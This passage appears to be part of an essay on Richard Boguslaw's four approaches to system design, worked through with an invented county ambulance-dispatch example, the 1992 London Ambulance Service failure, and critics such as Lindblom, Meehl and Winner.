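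Software developers have their own version of the argument, which the programmer Richard Gabriel proposed half-seriously in 1991 and which became known as "worse is better." According to Gabriel's *Designed as Designer*, the most enduring products come from releasing an adequate design and letting users help shape it. Users learn things about a working product that its designers could not have learned from a plan. They also come to rely on its faults, which makes them harder to remove.

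### Starting from scratch

Churchman thought it useful to ask how people would design a system from scratch, even though nobody can throw away all the existing equipment. An ideal design would show what the system is for, supply standards for changing the existing system, and serve as "a challenge to reality."

A small example shows why an ad hoc designer might need the challenge. Two towns of equal size lie at the ends of a 24-mile road. Both of the county's ambulances wait at a garage halfway between them, drive a mile a minute, and take turns answering calls. Moving them into the towns would put one ambulance at each end, but getting out of a town garage takes two minutes longer. The county could also replace the turns with a rule that the nearest crew goes, but finding out which crew is nearest takes a minute. If calls come from the two town centres, equally often and one at a time, the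 average response times are:

| Position of the ambulances | Crews take turns | Nearest crew goes |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the halfway garage | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |
| One in each town | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

Each change alone makes the service worse, but together they cut the response time by three-quarters. A careful ad hoc designer who tries one change at a time will see that the service got worse and go back to the 12-minute response time, and better monitoring makes this more certain.

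Churchman's account of separable parts explains why improving a system one part at a time can fail. Let T(x, y) be the effectiveness of a system, where x is the state of one part and y the state of another. The parts are separable if T(x, y) = A(x) + B(y), so that the effect of changing one doesn't depend on the other. Two men digging a trench are nearly separable, because each man's work adds to the total. The parts of the ambulance system aren't separable, because moving the ambulances into the towns adds two minutes under one rule and saves ten under the other. A designer can safely improve separable parts one by one, but when parts aren't separable, the designer may have to pass through a worse arrangement to reach the best one.

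Lindblom's defenders can answer that small steps, taken quickly, can add up to drastic change. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a summary of his work, makes this point while acknowledging the danger of thinking timidly. It holds as long as most of the steps are improvements, or the designer will tolerate some that aren't. In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that Lindblom's method suits only cases where present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. A county with a 12-minute response time may well consider its policy satisfactory if nobody has worked out that 3 minutes is possible.

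Fresh starts have a different weakness. They can discard knowledge that the old arrangement contained but nobody wrote into the specification, as happened in October 1992 when the London Ambulance Service replaced a largely manual dispatching system with a computerised one across the whole city at once. The program needed almost perfect information about where the ambulances were and what they were doing. As that information deteriorated, the program sent two vehicles to some calls and none to others, and anxious callers rang again, which added to the load. Staff went back to a partly manual system the next day, and to paper altogether when the program stopped working a week later. The official inquiry found that a new control room layout had left staff in unfamiliar positions, without paper to fall back on, and less able to work with the colleagues they had solved problems with before.

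Churchman and Lindblom viewed that kind of knowledge differently. Churchman observed that people who work in a system rarely ask whether it could be quite different. Lindblom, as Travelwest summarises him, stressed that officials know the past steps that led to the present one and outsiders don't, so each side can talk sensibly and still baffle the other. Both can be right about the same person, since an ambulance driver may know every bend in the 24-mile road but never have asked why the garage is in the middle of it.

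London eventually computerised its dispatching. The service introduced a second system in 1996, starting with call taking and adding other functions in stages.

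## Where the approaches disagree: foresight, unforeseen events and human judgment

At nine on a winter evening, a fire destroys the county's telephone exchange, and nobody can phone for an ambulance. A taxi driver reports a crash over his firm's radio, and the firm sends someone to the dispatch desk. Three other drivers pass the same crash, and each stops at a different place to report it. A farmer whose wife has collapsed walks two miles to an ambulance garage.

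How well the county copes depends on the design of its desk. The four desks below are invented examples and do not come from Boguslaw. Each follows a single approach more strictly than a real county's desk would.

### One failure at four desks

The formalist used the rate and length of telephone calls to calculate the number of dispatchers and the rule for bringing in a second one. A good formalist would also have used the model to detect when the model had failed. If calls arrive at random at 8 an hour, the chance of a gap longer than t hours between two calls is e^(−8t), or about 1 in 3,000 for a gap of an hour. The desk takes 192 calls a day, so an alarm that rings after an hour without a call would go off falsely about once a fortnight, and one that rings after 45 minutes would do so about every other day. The designer can therefore choose in advance how many false alarms to accept for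 an earlier warning.

The alarm doesn't help the dispatcher deal with the messenger from the taxi firm. The program uses callers' numbers to match repeated calls about one accident. Without those numbers, it counts four reports of the crash as four crashes. Nobody can telephone the designer, who is the only person allowed to change the program.

At the heuristic desk, the county gave its staff principles, one of which was to make sure that people who need help can reach it. The dispatcher sends the ambulances to crossroads and fire stations, as she would after a storm. Then one of the drivers tells a crew at a crossroads about the crash. The crew must either keep the injured waiting or leave nobody at the crossroads to help the next person who comes. Every crew holds the principle and may decide for itself, so two crews may set off for the same crash, each for a good reason.

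The operating-unit designer treats the telephone as a failed unit, and the supervisor looks for another that can do its job. Radios in taxis and police cars can carry some of the reports. How quickly the farmer gets help depends on whom the county hired. Crews trained to assess patients can question him at the garage door and leave at once, but drivers trained only to follow instructions must wait for a dispatcher to give them. The supervisor may exchange or rearrange the units, and each unit may act only within its job.

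The ad hoc desk is the result of earlier repairs. Its staff put a table by the door and write each report on a slip of paper. After two crews turn up at the same crash, the staff pin a map to the wall and mark every accident on it before any crew leaves. Whoever is present decides what to do, and the staff work out what to change from the next mistake. They learn quickly, but some of their mistakes harm patients. Luck matters too, since someone may have thrown out the map after years of disuse.

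| Desk | Settled beforehand | When the telephones fail | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalist | Staffing and rules, based on telephone calls | An alarm rings, but the program can't match other reports | The designer |
| Heuristic | Principles | Ambulances go where people can find them, sometimes two to one crash | The dispatcher and the crews |
| Operating-unit | The abilities of people and equipment | Other radios replace the telephones | The supervisor, and each unit within its job |
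| Ad hoc | Only what earlier changes left in place | Staff improvise and correct their mistakes | Whoever is present |

### Can anyone list the situations in advance?

A formalist could say that the fire belonged on a list of events to plan for, because telephone exchanges do catch fire. In 1975, a fire in a New York exchange on Second Avenue cut off about 170,000 telephones for about three weeks. After each such event, designers can add it to the list and plan a response. An ad hoc designer would reply that new kinds of trouble turn up at least as fast as anyone can add them.

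This is partly a question of fact, and the county's log of past disruptions could help answer it. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of events. If the log has 60 disruptions, and 12 kinds have occurred only once, the estimate is 12/60, or 20%. Suppose that ten years later the log has 120 disruptions. If only 6 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate has fallen to 5%, and the formalist's list is nearly complete. If 24 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate is still 20%, and the list is no closer to complete.

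The result depends on what counts as a kind of event. "Telephones dead" is one kind, and "telephones dead while the roads are icy" is another. With broad enough categories, a designer can list everything in advance, but crews will no longer be able to work out from the list what to do. Boguslaw and Porter's definition of an established situation guards against this, because it requires designers to specify the consequences of possible actions as well as the event. In a fair test, designers would therefore write down each situation with its planned response, and outsiders would later count how many disruptions were on the list and how often the response worked.

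Even a good count of the unlisted events wouldn't be enough to decide how much to spend on them, because if only one disruption in twenty is new, that one may still kill the most people.

### Deciding once or deciding all evening

A formalist relies on judgement as much as anyone, but uses most of it early. According to Turner's *Cognitive Models of System Design* (1986), people in engineering and architecture don't regard strict calculation as designing, because the answer follows automatically from the method and the data. The creative part is choosing the method or putting the problem into a form that a calculation can solve. At the dispatch desk, the designer did this by deciding to measure demand by telephone calls. The operating-unit designer also judges early, by choosing the people. When the design relies on principles or small changes, the staff have to keep making judgements all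 evening.

There is a good case for deciding once, because a designer has time to check the arithmetic and two patients with the same illness get the same service whoever is on duty. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and in all but one the formulas did about as well or better. But Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. An equation may correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg can tell that he probably won't go this week. The exchange fire is the same kind of exception, but it affects the whole county.

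People who may overrule a formula can also mistake an ordinary case for a broken-leg case. Whether to let them overrule it depends on how often they are right, how much a justified override helps and how much an unjustified one harms. Suppose a justified override gets an ambulance to a patient 20 minutes sooner, and an unjustified one delays it by 5 minutes. If p is the share of overrides that are justified, discretion saves time on average when 20p > 5(1 − p), or when more than one override in five is justified. Planners could estimate p by running drills in which some crews must follow the rules and others may depart from them. The drills would have to include ordinary evenings, because that is when needless overrides do harm. The Navy studies of rigid and flexible crews suggest that crews following the rules would do better in some emergencies too.

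The historical evidence is less clear. In *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, Winner (1977) uses Germany's 1914 war plan to illustrate the inflexibility of large systems. On 1 August the Kaiser, who briefly believed that France would stay neutral, wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The railway timetables had taken years to prepare. After the war, General von Staab, who had headed the army's railway division, published calculations to show that he could have moved most of the army east within two weeks. If he was right, the timetables were more flexible than Moltke claimed. But Staab made his calculations in peacetime and never had to carry out the move.

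The dispute affects who should be in charge as well as how well the system performs. Winner quotes the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon: "A scientist, my friends, is a man who predicts." Saint-Simon thought this power of prediction made scientists superior to everyone else, and he wanted experts to manage France. On that reasoning, the designer's claim to command the dispatch desk is weakest on the night of the fire, which the designer failed to predict. The designer still has a claim, because someone who didn't foresee the fire may know more than anyone else about how to route reports around a dead exchange. But that claim rests on skill in repair, and the dispatcher may be more skilled.

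### Whether people and machines stay as specified

The operating-unit approach depends on units that keep behaving as they did when the designer tested them. The county's radio got 97% of messages through. Suppose that messages last ten seconds and begin at random, that the senders are too far apart to hear one another, and that two overlapping messages spoil each other. A message then gets through only if no other begins in the ten seconds before or after it starts. At a rate of r messages a second, the chance of this is e^(−20r). With 5.5 messages an hour, the chance is 97%, as in the specification. When the telephones fail and the number rises to 120 an hour, it falls to 51%, even though the radio itself has not changed.

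An operating-unit designer can fairly reply that 97% was a poor specification, and that a good one would state the radio's reliability at every load. But such a specification is a small formal model, and it covers only the conditions its author thought to include.

People change in ways that are harder to write down. Tonight the dispatcher has to listen to frightened people standing in front of her, which she has never done before, and by three in the morning she is tired. She may also do better than her record suggests, because she grew up in the valley and knows which farm the man at the door means. Seligman (1966), in *It's No Accident*, attacked planners who treat such variation only as a fault. He wrote that planners look for reliability, but human beings are "notoriously unreliable," and that this may be their salvation. He added that even Stalin's Russia had failed to produce a new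 Soviet type of person.

This has some force as an argument against tyranny, because rulers have trouble controlling people they can't predict. It doesn't help the farmer, who wants a reliable ambulance. He needs a dispatcher who reliably tries to help him but varies her methods, and a single reliability figure doesn't measure her aim and her methods separately.

The county would need to measure the same dispatcher repeatedly. It could give her similar cases at the start and end of a shift, on quiet nights, in drills without telephones, and again a year later. If her results hardly varied, the original specification would be good enough to design with. If they varied in regular ways, the designer could add the hour and the workload to the specification. If they varied widely without a pattern, the county would have to watch the system and keep adjusting it, regardless of the specification.

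### Mixed projects and missing users

Boguslaw's four approaches describe parts of a project better than whole projects. A sensible county would combine them when setting up a dispatch desk. It could use a queueing model to decide how many dispatchers to hire, give them principles for handling unusual events, buy standard radios, and put up road signs one parish at a time.

The boundaries between the approaches also shift. A principle stated precisely enough becomes a rule, and an operating unit specified fully enough becomes a model. One way to distinguish the approaches is to ask what a designer would give up last. After the fire, a formalist adds a variable for dead telephones to the model, while an operating-unit designer looks for a better radio. Someone who works from principles may drop both the model and the radio but keep the principle. An ad hoc designer has no such commitment and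 asks only what to change next.

Research on how people design gives another reason not to rely too much on starting points. According to Turner, Malhotra studied conversations between people trying to solve real design problems. Examining a possible solution often uncovered a new requirement, which started another round of design. The problem and solution developed together, so it would be hard to say which the designers had started from.

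*A System of Systems Approaches* offers a different typology from Boguslaw's. It distinguishes analytic reduction, synthetic integration, creative design and holistic meditation, and presents each in a dialogue between a master and a scholar. Analytic reduction is close to Boguslaw's formalism, but holistic meditation has no counterpart among his approaches, and none of the four corresponds to his approach of designing from known units. The author argues for a pluralism of methods, which seems right for practice but leaves a designer to decide what to do when two methods give different answers.

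A more serious omission is the people who will use the system or depend on it. All four approaches concern what the designer starts from, and none specifies who the designer should be. Winner describes an extreme case, Saint-Simon's plan for a French parliament of experts. One chamber of two hundred engineers and a few artists would draw up a plan for the whole country, a second of mathematicians and pure scientists would judge it, and a third of industrialists would carry it out. Members would hold their seats because of their professional competence, and the rest of the population would have no vote. Such a parliament could use any or all of the four approaches.

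Designers in Scandinavia later made user participation a method of its own. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, researchers worked with Nordic graphic workers' unions on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. They built cheap mock-ups of the equipment, which typographers used to act out their work before anyone wrote the software. A defender of Boguslaw's scheme could rightly say that participation is a separate question, since users can help choose a model's objective or a set of principles. But the classification then needs a second dimension, because a desk that the valley's residents helped design may differ more from one designed without them than a formalist desk does from a heuristic one.

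Participation also has difficulties. Turner notes that designers tend to assume users know what information they need and will share this freely. The management theorist Russell Ackoff had argued that most users don't know, and organisational politics gives some of them reasons to keep quiet. For example, a dispatcher who uses the telephone to recover failed radio messages may not tell a manager who could treat this as a breach of procedure.

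### Life-cycle design and prototyping

By the 1980s, designers of information systems were arguing over a simpler choice, between two basic strategies that Turner distinguished. In the life-cycle approach, designers analyse what the client needs, then design the system, then write the programs. Each stage overlaps with the next and usually produces a description for the people who take over. In prototyping, designers build a working system as soon as they have a rough idea of the requirements, and adjust it after the client has used it. They may never write a separate statement of requirements.

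Life-cycle design, like the formalist approach, settles as much as possible beforehand, but its requirements are often written in ordinary prose and may contain no model that can be used for calculation. Prototyping, like the ad hoc approach, makes small corrections, but the prototype may be entirely new, whereas an ad hoc designer changes what already exists.

Turner thought that prototyping fitted the way people design. He had given experienced students the same problem and compared their diagrams of how data should move through the system. The most common strategy was to divide the work by business function, though the students who used it chose different functions. Others divided it by type of processing, such as updating a file, or by what happened at the same time. They could all explain their reasoning clearly, but couldn't persuade one another that their own approach was better. Malhotra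 found similar variety when he asked experienced subjects to design a system for answering queries. In a more detailed follow-up, all the designs differed and contained errors.

Turner concluded that design in practice is "ad hoc and associative" and depends on the designer's own experience. He was describing how designers think, not Boguslaw's ad hoc approach, and a designer can reach a formal model by a disorderly route. The experiments don't show that orderly methods fail, since twenty different designs might all be acceptable. Turner noted that if many solutions are about equally good, a designer only has to recognise one that will do. The studies are better evidence against the belief that the life-cycle method leads any competent designer to the same system.

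Prototyping has a more serious weakness for the dispatch desk, which is that feedback from use covers only the events that occur during use. The county could try out a prototype for two years, improve it every week and still not learn what would happen if the telephone exchange failed. Someone writing a statement of requirements might have asked that question. But Turner saw no way to find all the errors in a design without building the system, so the written answer might not work. The county could get some of the benefit of both approaches by building the prototype and then disconnecting its telephones for an evening, while the old desk kept running next door.

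### Whose side the book was on

The book's early readers differed over whether Boguslaw was warning people about system designers or promoting them. The psychologist Maynard Shelly wrote two pages about it in a journal for naval planners. McLuhan and Nevitt presented the book as a picture of a world with less and less room for people. Their passage may not have named its author. William Kuhns's dictionary of McLuhan's quotations prints Boguslaw's name in square brackets, which suggests that the compiler added it.

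Seligman, in his attack on planners, also wrote of "a new breed of utopians" a year after Boguslaw's book came out. He meant scientists, engineers, systems men, computer experts and corporate oligarchs, whose purpose, he thought, was to control others. The likeness to Boguslaw's title may be a coincidence, since Seligman was reviewing another book, Michael Harrington's *The Accidental Century*, and the passage doesn't name Boguslaw.

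Winner took the opposite view from McLuhan and Nevitt. In a chapter on technocracy, or rule by scientific and technical elites, he called *The New Utopians* a "panegyric," a work of praise. He thought the book appeared to warn the public about systems analysts while doing for them what Frederick Taylor's *Principles of Scientific Management* had done for a new class of managers. In his view, stern warnings in technocratic writing often hide wholehearted approval, because signs of a new power impress readers more than half-hearted moral worries do.

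Winner's suspicion is clever but difficult to test, because by his reasoning a warning and a tribute both count as praise. He also devotes only one sentence specifically to the book. The sociologists who honoured it with an award named after C. Wright Mills, a fierce critic of American elites, presumably read the warning as sincere. Still, the four approaches give Winner's charge some support. They set out the choices open to a designer, but not those open to the farmer at the garage door, and a designer may find them useful whether or not Boguslaw approves of designers.
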